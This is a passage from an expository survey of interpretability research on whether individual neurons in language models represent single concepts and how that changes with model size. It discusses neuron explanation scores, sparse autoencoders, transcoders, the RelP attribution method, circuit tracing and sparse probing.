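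The comparison still favors the directions, because the search adjusted each one to raise its score but left the neurons as they were after training. A high average score also doesn't show how many distinct directions like these exist, or whether the model uses them.

The result doesn't establish superposition either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that mixed neurons also appear when a layer has no more features than neurons, if the features are rotated away from the neurons. Suppose French text raises neurons A and B above their usual levels, while Go code raises A and lowers B. A responds to both features, even though there are only two features and two neurons. The sum of the two neurons' activations isolates French, and the difference isolates Go, so a search over directions would succeed without superposition. The experiment also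 covered only one layer of one model, so it can't show whether neurons line up with features less well in larger models.

### What can lower a score

The fall in scores with size supports the argument about crowding only if it comes from neurons becoming more mixed. Several other things also lower explanation scores, and any that grows stronger with size could produce the same trend.

Mixing meanings can lower a neuron's score. The river neuron might, in a second six-token test passage, fire at 8 on the word "invoice" and nowhere else. The description "rivers and flooding" would predict zero for that whole passage, and the score would drop from 0.75 to 0.59, although the description fits the river passage as well as before. Part of this drop comes from asking for one short description. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's meanings before describing them, and in three open models this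 gave higher correlations than a single-pass description. A neuron with two or three clear meanings may be tedious to describe but still explainable.

A neuron can also respond to one thing that is hard to put into words. OpenAI's summary lists this possibility, including concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. The problem probably gets worse in later layers. A neuron in a later layer might do something simple with the previous layer's features, such as firing when two of them occur together, but still need a long description in terms of the input text. Larger models have more layers where this could happen, and the effect would look like crowding even if every neuron had a single meaning.

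Scores also depend on the models that write and test the descriptions. Lee and colleagues replaced OpenAI's list of tokens and activations with the plain excerpt followed by its most active tokens. With the older and weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average score on randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it rose only from 0.121 to 0.124, so OpenAI's awkward format was not what limited GPT-4's score.

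The simulator is a separate source of error. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) kept GPT-4's descriptions of 400 of OpenAI's neurons but replaced GPT-4 as the simulator with Jev, a commercial model. The average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197, and it fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons. So the original descriptions contain information about their neurons, some of which GPT-4 failed to use as a simulator.

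Chen also found that a predictor can outscore GPT-4 without distinguishing between the tokens in a passage. OpenAI's test sets combine the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones, because a neuron that rarely fires may not fire at all in a purely random sample. A simulator can therefore raise its score by predicting which passages activate the neuron, as well as which tokens within them do. Chen built a predictor that gave every token its passage's average activation, without using the text or the description. It scored 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. A cruder rule, which gave 1 to every token in the five strongest passages and 0 to the rest, scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. So 0.16 can't be read as the fraction of a neuron's behaviour that its description captures. Chen stresses that this is a problem with the level of a score and doesn't show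 that published rankings are wrong, so it doesn't refute the fall in scores with model size, which is a ranking.

However, changing the passages can change the ranking of individual units. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from sparse autoencoders in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then scored the same features again on new activating examples from the same body of text. Lasting differences between features accounted for almost none of the variation in simulation scores in either model, so a feature that scored well on one draw was no more likely than any other to score well on the next.

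Averages were more stable, which is reassuring for a comparison of model sizes. But in the smaller model, the average still ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four bodies of text. That spread is nearly as large as the average score in GPT-2 XL, though the units differ and the figures aren't directly comparable. A comparison between models therefore depends heavily on using the same passages for each.

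Any fixed set of passages can miss rare features. OpenAI's 60,000 excerpts contain 3.84 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens will probably not appear in them, and its neuron's "top" excerpts will show only weak or incidental firing. If larger models dedicate more neurons to rare patterns, as Voita and colleagues suspect, their neurons would score worse on the same excerpts because they are more specialised. The excerpts are also too short to reveal a neuron that depends on text several paragraphs earlier.

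### Is the effect about size or depth?

In its summary, OpenAI says the results are poor on larger models "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Larger models usually have more layers, so a larger share of their neurons is at depths that smaller models don't reach, and that alone could lower the average explanation score.

Suppose scores depend only on layer number and average 0.30 in layers 1 to 12, 0.20 in layers 13 to 24, and 0.10 after that. A 24-layer model would then average 0.25 and a 48-layer model 0.175, even though the first 24 layers are equally easy to explain in both. If scores instead depend only on relative depth, so that the last quarter of the network is always the hardest to explain, both models would have the same average, and a fall with size would need some other cause. An average over all layers can't distinguish these cases. Doing so requires scores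 on the same passages from models of several sizes, compared both at the same layer number and at the same relative depth.

If depth explains the fall, larger models still have worse explanations on average. But the fall would then support the argument about crowding only if later layers are more crowded, as Voita and colleagues expected.

There is some evidence that mixing doesn't fully explain the effect of depth. Atkinson and Feucht also review *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language With Language Models*, which used a different scoring method on BERT, an older language model from Google. Instead of neurons, it described features learned by a sparse dictionary, a forerunner of the sparse autoencoder. Such methods are meant to separate mixed features, but the scores still got worse in later layers. The properties in those layers may be more abstract, or the dictionary may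 have separated them less well.

Later layers are not always harder to explain. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the OpenAI pipeline and described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. In some of the later layers, the average hides two clusters of neurons, one with good descriptions and one without.

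Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but 32 layers instead of 48. Choi and colleagues scored 100 Llama neurons using an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, the approach closest to OpenAI's. The average score was 0.38, compared with 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. This result fits the depth explanation and counts against any simple rule that scores fall with size. It is weak evidence on both points, however, because much else differed between the two studies. Choi and colleagues used different texts, scored each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and kept the best of 25 descriptions for each. They also trained their explainer on descriptions that had already scored well.

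## The view that weak search methods make neurons look unreadable

When Chen replaced only the simulator, OpenAI's neurons scored higher, so they had seemed unreadable partly because the tools were poor. Arora and colleagues go further, arguing that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they measured them at the wrong place in the network and ranked them with a noisy method. When the team changed both, neurons did about as well as the learned features that many researchers now use instead.

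### Why many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores its features as directions spread over many neurons, a search should look for those directions. OpenAI's direction search found them one at a time, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands together. Given a vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream at one token, it computes

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

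The list $f$ is longer than $x$, often by a factor of eight or more, and the nonlinearity $g$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while few entries of $f$ are active. Each entry is then a candidate feature. In the earlier example, where two neurons share French, Go code and legal text, an SAE could learn a separate entry for each of the three kinds of text, so legal text would activate one feature instead of two neurons.

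*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) helped popularise the use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features. SAE features scored better than neurons on automated interpretability tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that extended the method to models with billions of parameters and found features for programming languages and sentiment.

SAEs also have faults. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never matches $x$ exactly, so researchers who want to preserve the model's behavior have to add the difference back as an uninterpretable error term. Feature splitting spreads one concept across several features. For example, an SAE might have separate features for Go imports, Go comments and Go error handling, but none for Go as a whole. Each SAE takes extra computing power to train, so tracking a model's features through training requires a lot of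 computation.

### Reading neurons before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by tracing circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. If a set of units suits the way the model computes, a circuit should need only a few of them.

The down-projection is the step in which an MLP uses its neurons' output weights to combine their activations $a_j$ into its output. Coordinate $i$ of the output is

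$$m_i = \sum_j a_j\, v_{j,i}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates, so every output coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates one at a time, so they are not a privileged basis.

Earlier circuit studies treated the MLP's output coordinates as neurons when comparing neurons with SAE features. Suppose one neuron detects plural subjects. Its activation is a single number before the down-projection, which then spreads its effect over thousands of output coordinates. A circuit built from those coordinates would need many of them to capture that effect. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection.

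### A less noisy way to rank neurons

To build a circuit, researchers need to know how much each unit affects the model's output. They can measure this directly with activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its value on a contrasting sentence and runs the model again. Testing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B at every token this way takes far too long.

Faster methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. But a gradient can mislead. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. At an activation of 4 the gradient is zero, although lowering the activation to 0 would lower the output by 2. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over several points along the way:

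$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v = v^{(i)}}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the activation on the original sentence, $v(x')$ is the activation on the contrasting one, $m$ is the output being explained, and the $v^{(i)}$ are evenly spaced values between the two activations. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct. However, the method has to calculate the gradient at every point, and its estimates are noisy in deep models.

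RelP, short for relevance patching, calculates them once:

$$\text{score}_{\text{RelP}}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \times \frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

"Frozen" means that the calculation treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by whatever factor it applied on this input. In the example, the curve turned 4 into 2, a factor of 0.5, so the score is again 2. RelP freezes the attention pattern and the rescaling of vectors in the same way. Gated MLPs need one more correction because they multiply two quantities. If those are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to the output. These changes affect only the ranking, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

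In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) checked the method against activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences that tested whether the model could identify who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, scores based on a single plain gradient had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects measured by patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. However, the researchers added up the scores of all the coordinates in each output, so the result doesn't show that RelP ranks single neurons accurately. They also compared RelP with integrated gradients in Pythia-70M and found similar faithfulness with less computation. The evidence that RelP picks better neurons comes from Arora and colleagues.

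### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Each sentence had a partner whose subject differed in number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The output $m$ was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. For each kind of sentence, Arora and colleagues ranked the units on 300 pairs, kept the $k$ highest-ranked as the circuit, and tested that circuit on 40 new pairs.

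They used two measures. Faithfulness shows whether the circuit is enough by itself, and completeness shows whether anything important remains outside it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full model. For $C$, every unit outside the circuit is set to its average activation, for $\overline{C}$ every unit inside it, and for $\varnothing$ every unit. Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 5 points, and by 1 point with every unit at its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.8 points, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2 points, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

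With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, though circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller. RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons, or 0.04 per cent of the total, gave near-perfect results on both measures. The SAE circuits could also include the error term as a unit, so their results didn't always come from the learned features alone.

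Neurons also needed much smaller circuits than the other representations when the ranking method used only the original sentences, with zero in place of the contrasting activation. Researchers often can't write a neat contrasting sentence for the behaviour they want to study, so this result is useful in practice. In Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, neurons again needed much smaller circuits than MLP outputs at both 2 and 9 billion parameters, and performed similarly to SAE features. Using a wider SAE made little difference.

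This is strong evidence that the choice of coordinates made neurons look worse than they were. The evidence for RelP is narrower. On a separate benchmark that traces whole attention heads and MLPs, RelP's average error was 0.08, lower than two versions of integrated gradients (0.10 and 0.16) but the same as a plain-gradient method. RelP's advantage may therefore matter most for small units such as neurons.

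### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could use a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first infer that Dallas is in Texas.

They measured each neuron's contribution to the model's five highest next-token scores and kept those that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the total. They also removed 12 neurons that were active in every dataset they tried. From the remaining 257, they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin. The groups matched those that Anthropic researchers had found with learned features in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

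Arora and colleagues tested each group by steering it with factors between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. This supports an intermediate step through Texas, because a direct link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain the change. However, the test used only one question and a factor chosen for each group. The experiment that steered a single neuron across all 50 questions is better evidence of a consistent role.

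The group names are also less precise than they sound. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". The names describe what the neurons seem to do for this question, which may be a small part of what they respond to in general.

### Important neurons and readable neurons

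The neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily concept neurons. A neuron that fires on both plural nouns and the names of chemicals could be very useful in an agreement circuit, but the test would never reveal its second meaning because none of the sentences mention chemistry. The 23 neurons in the Texas example are only 9 per cent of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

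Some neurons in these circuits are more readable than their automatic descriptions suggest. In the agreement circuit, one neuron's description is about words for qualities or categories, but its top-activating examples are plural nouns in several languages. Another neuron produces large positive values on the English word "it" and large negative values on Russian nouns and pronouns. Someone who pooled the positive and negative examples would find the neuron incoherent, although each set makes some sense alone. In a separate test on 10,000 addition problems, one neuron contributed almost exclusively when the sum ended in 7. Its description was about years in discussions of American presidents, so a search through the descriptions for arithmetic neurons would probably miss it.

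A neuron can also affect an answer without carrying any information about the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that influenced how Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so they contributed to the answers without distinguishing one capital from another.

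The 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues removed may be of this kind. RelP multiplies the gradient by the whole activation when there is no contrasting sentence, so a neuron that is always on can score highly. When there is one, RelP multiplies the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences, so a constant neuron scores zero.

Yavuz also studied two-step questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made "Simba" a more likely answer than "Scar" in the models. Across all the questions, this kind of change succeeded in 28 cases, and one to eight of the 12 neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28, either of two sets with no neurons in common was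 enough. Finding a neuron that changes an answer therefore doesn't establish that the model has a single neuron for that step.

Weak evidence suggests that influential neurons are easier to read than most. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* ranked all 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B by the change in their activation between two similar prompts, multiplied by the gradient. The top-ranked neurons had peaks averaging 7.95 standard deviations, compared with 4.13 for all neurons, and their patterns were easier to interpret across prompts. But neurons rank higher when their activation changes more, so this method would favour neurons with high peaks even if they were no more readable. The work took about 20 hours and used only a few kinds of prompt.

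### Do SAE features separate concepts better?

The most direct contrary evidence comes from Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They measured how differently a unit behaves on different concepts. For each of $k$ concepts, such as world news, sport, business and science, they estimated the distribution $p_i$ of the unit's activations. With $\bar p$ as the average of these distributions and $H$ as entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the separability score is

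$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

A unit that behaves identically on every concept scores 0, and one whose activations never overlap between concepts scores 1. This is fairer than counting the concepts on which a unit fires, because a unit could fire at about 2 on sport and about 9 on business and still distinguish them perfectly. The researchers averaged the score over all units. Their results for Gemma 2 2B were:

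| Dataset | Model's own units | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

SAE features also scored higher on all five datasets in an eight-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. With the team's method for suppressing one concept while preserving the others, SAE features gave more selective results than the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons.

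The difference is large and consistent, but the model's own units in this study are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer, not MLP neurons. These coordinates have the same problem as MLP output coordinates. The study shows that SAE features separate concepts better than those coordinates do, but not how they compare with neurons read before the down-projection. The score may also favour rare features. It gives a unit a perfect 1 if all of its activations come from one concept, so a feature that fired on a single sports article would count as perfectly separated.

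### Neurons inside learned features

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with real MLP neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict the whole MLP's output from its input, using a large set of rarely active features. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the strongest neuron activations in each layer and treated each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate units.

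Neurons matched or beat the transcoder at detecting a labelled concept in all eight comparisons. On a test of how coherent a unit's examples are, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their highest activations, but clearly worse when the examples came from their whole activation range. Looking only at top-activating examples therefore makes neurons seem more readable than they are.

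Transcoders did much better than neurons on two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Yet the neurons distinguished the phrases almost perfectly on labelled examples, with a score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance. This fits the earlier finding that "social security" neurons in Pythia passed such a test but also fired on many unrelated phrases. There were also signs that some neurons really do mix concepts. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active and none was dedicated to the colour, while some transcoder features combined a few neurons into a clean signal for red.

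Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for over half of all feature activations in the later layers, and they were also the features the transcoders learned most reliably. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and in most settings more than half of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 that reappeared in its partner, while the layer itself has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if each neuron's two sides are counted separately. Some of the other features may well be readable, but it is less clear that the model uses them.

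### Could better methods explain the effect of size?

Weak search methods could explain why neurons look less readable in larger models only if the methods get weaker as models grow. Gradient methods might, because they become less reliable in deep networks. But noisy attribution can't explain the fall in OpenAI's explanation scores, because OpenAI used activations from before the down-projection and didn't choose neurons with gradients. Arora and colleagues tested only three models, with 2, 8 and 9 billion parameters, and didn't measure whether readability changed between them.

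Shabalin and Piotrowski covered a wider range of model sizes, using the Gemma family. Copies of neurons made up 5.9 per cent of late-layer transcoder features at 1 billion parameters and 37.1 per cent at 27 billion. These copies' share of feature activations rose from 57.9 to 82.8 per cent. But the transcoders had the same number of features at every size, while the larger models had more neurons to copy. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the growing share of features to this difference, and it may explain the rise in activations too. The increases therefore may not show that neurons become better units as models grow.

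## Does a given concept gain its own neuron in a larger model?

A more direct test of the effect of size is to choose a concept, such as French text, and look for the neuron that best detects it in models of several sizes. Gurnee and colleagues did this for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. Some concepts gained a good neuron only in the larger models. Others had equally good neurons at every size, and a few had better ones in the smallest models. Researchers on both sides of the argument now cite these results.

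### Sparse probing, step by step

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled feature of the text from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons, so at $k = 1$ it can only compare one neuron's activation with a threshold.

To look for language neurons, Gurnee and colleagues took about 28,000 labelled passages in nine languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They averaged each neuron's activation over each passage, because nobody knows in advance which tokens a French neuron will fire on. But a neuron that fires only on French nouns also has a high average on French passages, so they later checked promising neurons token by token.

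The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Suppose researchers are looking for a politician neuron and use politicians' names as the positives. If the only negatives are other people's names, a neuron for anything political will pass. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people's names will pass, because few random tokens are names. For French, the negatives were passages in the other eight languages.

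Next comes a quick filter. For each neuron $j$, the researchers took its average activation on the positive examples $P$ and subtracted its average on the negative examples $N$:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N} a_{ij}$$

They kept the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest differences. They then fitted a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability that the passage is French:

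$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta_0-\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j a_j\big)}, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $S$ is the set of neurons in use and $\beta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The researchers dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, refitted the classifier, and repeated this until $k$ fell from 256 to 1. At each $k$ they measured F1 on held-out passages, and they reported the best layer.

The filter keeps a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. It keeps half of the 2,048 neurons in each layer of Pythia-70M, but only one in sixteen of the 16,384 in each layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filter also favours neurons with large activations. A neuron that outputs 0.1 on French and 0 on everything else detects French perfectly, but it ranks below a noisy neuron that averages 3 on French and 2 on other languages. If the filter discards good neurons, it probably discards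 more of them in the larger models.

### Mutual information and average precision

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation $a$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$:

$$I(a;y) = H(y) - H(y\mid a)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $H(y\mid a)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. Unlike a probe with a single cut-off, mutual information can capture patterns other than "high means French". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on English, 1 on French and 2 on German, in equal amounts of text. Its activation identifies French with certainty, but a probe that predicts French above 0.5 also accepts all the German, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Few people would call this neuron a French detector, so high mutual information with a label doesn't make a neuron a concept neuron for that label.

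Gurnee and colleagues compared several ranking methods, averaging the results over models and features:

| Ranking method | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a full classifier | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

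Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of $k$ neurons and, given enough time, proves that no other set would do better. For single neurons, it did no better than difference in means, which subtracts two averages. But every method started from neurons that had passed a difference-in-means filter, so the comparison couldn't reveal good neurons that the filter had removed.

In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) calculated the mutual information between every unit and every concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. On hospital records labelled with diagnoses, sparse probes missed the units most selective for a single diagnosis. They defined selectivity as the share of a unit's total mutual information that belongs to one concept, which sparse probes don't try to maximise. TabPFN is not a language model, so the size of the problem for text is unknown.

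Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used average precision, which needs no fitted classifier. They took a unit's highest activation in each sentence and sorted the sentences from highest to lowest. If $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th sentence that contains the concept, and there are $n$ such sentences, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

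If the three sentences about football rank first, second and fourth, the unit's score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92. A unit that ranks every football sentence above all the others scores 1. Suau and colleagues call a unit an expert for a concept if its score passes a chosen threshold.

### From 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

The Pythia comparison used features from ten collections. The features included natural and programming languages, the source of a document, parts of speech, verb tense and other word forms, capitalisation, two-word phrases, LaTeX markup, and facts about people such as their occupation. The seven models had between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. They all trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

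On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given F1. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people, and some of these features had a good single neuron only in the larger models. Gurnee and colleagues explain this with the quantization hypothesis, which holds that models learn features in order of how much each one reduces prediction error, and that larger models learn more of them. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) similarly reports that toy networks with more neurons learned more monosemantic solutions.

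Parts of speech and two-word phrases scored about the same at every model size. According to the quantization hypothesis, even the smallest model has learned these features. But for the phrases, a constant score is weak evidence about whether they have their own neurons, because neurons shared with unrelated phrases also score almost perfectly. The score would therefore hardly change if a larger model gave "social security" its own neuron.

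The results for individual features were also less orderly than the averages. Gurnee and colleagues report that some dedicated neurons appeared "somewhat randomly" as model size increased. They tested only one trained model at each size, so some of these neurons could have appeared by chance in a particular training run.

### How splitting lowers the score for capitals

For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. This may be because a capitals neuron splits into more specialised ones in larger models. To illustrate the effect on a probe with invented figures, suppose a text has 1,000 capitalised tokens, of which 400 are abbreviations, 300 are constants in code and 300 are shouting.

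| | One capitals neuron in a small model | Abbreviation neuron in a large model | All three specialised neurons in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised tokens detected | 800 | 400 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 for "capitals" | 0.84 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The best single-neuron F1 falls from 0.84 in the smaller model to 0.57 in the larger one, although the larger model detects every capitalised token and also distinguishes the reasons for the capitals. Looking only at $k = 1$ would make the concept seem harder to find in the larger model.

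A drop in F1 could also mean that the larger model spreads the feature over polysemantic neurons, but those would have many false positives, and the abbreviation neuron has none. The largest Pythia model has a real neuron with similarly high precision and low recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Another neuron fires on every passive verb but also on adjacent prepositions, so it has high recall and low precision.

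Gurnee and colleagues didn't show that a particular neuron for capitals had split. They suggest that future work could test for splitting by predicting a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones. Splitting can also turn a concept neuron into several token-level neurons. In earlier work on transformers, a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model seemed to become separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters in a larger one. In that case, the larger model would represent more detail but have fewer concept neurons for hexadecimal text.

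### Expert units for words and for meanings

Suau and colleagues applied their method to 1,641 concepts, each a particular dictionary sense of a word. For 1,344 concepts, the negative sentences didn't contain the word. For the other 297, the negative sentences used the word with a different meaning, such as "note" in music rather than a written reminder. The table gives the number of concepts with at least one expert unit. The threshold for an expert unit was an average precision of 0.997 in the first group and 0.985 in the second.

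| Model | Parameters | Word present or absent (of 1,344) | Same word, different meaning (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 24 | 4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 49 | 9 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 202 | 10 |
| BERT base | 110 million | 14 | 17 |
| BERT large | 330 million | 101 | 17 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 23 | 11 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 197 | 15 |

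The number in the first group rises steeply with size in all three families. However, a neuron that fires on the word "football" wherever it appears would count as an expert in this group. The second group is a better test of meaning, and its numbers barely change. Most of the growth could therefore come from better word detectors, like the token detectors that Voita and colleagues counted in OPT. Larger models also have more units, so one of them is more likely to pass a strict threshold. The search covered the outputs of attention layers as well as MLPs, so some of the experts aren't neurons in the usual sense.

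Factors other than size matter here too. RoBERTa large is about the same size as BERT large but has nearly twice as many experts in the first group. Suau and colleagues attribute this difference to changes in RoBERTa's training.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used the same method on Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. A language model wrote stories and factual descriptions about everyday concepts such as "cat", and texts about other concepts served as negative examples. Larger models had more experts per concept, even as a share of all their neurons. The difference grew at stricter thresholds, where the smaller models lost more of their experts.

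This extends the comparison to a larger model than Gurnee and colleagues tested, and shows a rise in the share of experts as well as their number. But having more experts for "cat" doesn't mean the model has a neuron specific to cats. In the 12-billion-parameter model, at the loosest threshold, 42 per cent of the units that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". These units respond to several related concepts, so adding up the experts for each word would count them several times.

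The extra experts also made little difference to how the models related concepts to one another. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how many experts each pair of concepts shared and compared this with people's similarity ratings. The correlation was 0.70 in the smallest model, 0.77 in the middle one and 0.79 in the largest. A model with 70 million parameters can apparently represent everyday concepts in a fairly human way, even though it has few highly selective units for them.

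### When a probe finds the wrong thing

A neuron can get a high F1 because of what the dataset leaves out. For each of 21 two-word phrases, Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase and 8,000 ending in a different pair with just one of the two words in the same position. A neuron could score well by distinguishing "social security" from "social media" and "national security". The test contained no passages ending in "prime factors" or other unrelated phrases, so only a search through much more text showed that the neuron fired on those too.

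The neuron for titles of scientific papers had a similar problem. It also responded to section headings, but these were too rare among the random negative tokens to affect its score. A probe score alone can't show whether a neuron responds to a broader concept, as this one does, or to a jumble of phrases.

All the passages in the language dataset come from parliamentary proceedings, so a neuron that responded only to the style or topics of French political speeches would do as well as a general French neuron. Testing a neuron on French fiction or recipes would help to rule this out.

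Probes can also make composition look like superposition. Suppose no single neuron detects athletes well, but five neurons together do. The feature might be spread over five polysemantic neurons (superposition), or the model might have a clean neuron for each of five sports (composition). If only one of the five neurons fires for each athlete, the neurons are probably detecting separate sports. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons of this kind. When they averaged these neurons' activations for each token in the vocabulary, most responded to everything about a sport, including its players, but the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

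Neurons that fire together for a concept don't always represent it in superposition. A model could represent living female footballers with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. All three would fire for the same person, as they might in superposition, but each would have a clear meaning. The concept would lack its own neuron only because the model builds it from simpler concepts.

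Some concepts didn't seem to be represented by a small set of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used a dataset of true and false statements to look for a neuron that detects falsehood. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. But the team suspected that the probe was detecting unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

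### Antverg and Belinkov's criticism

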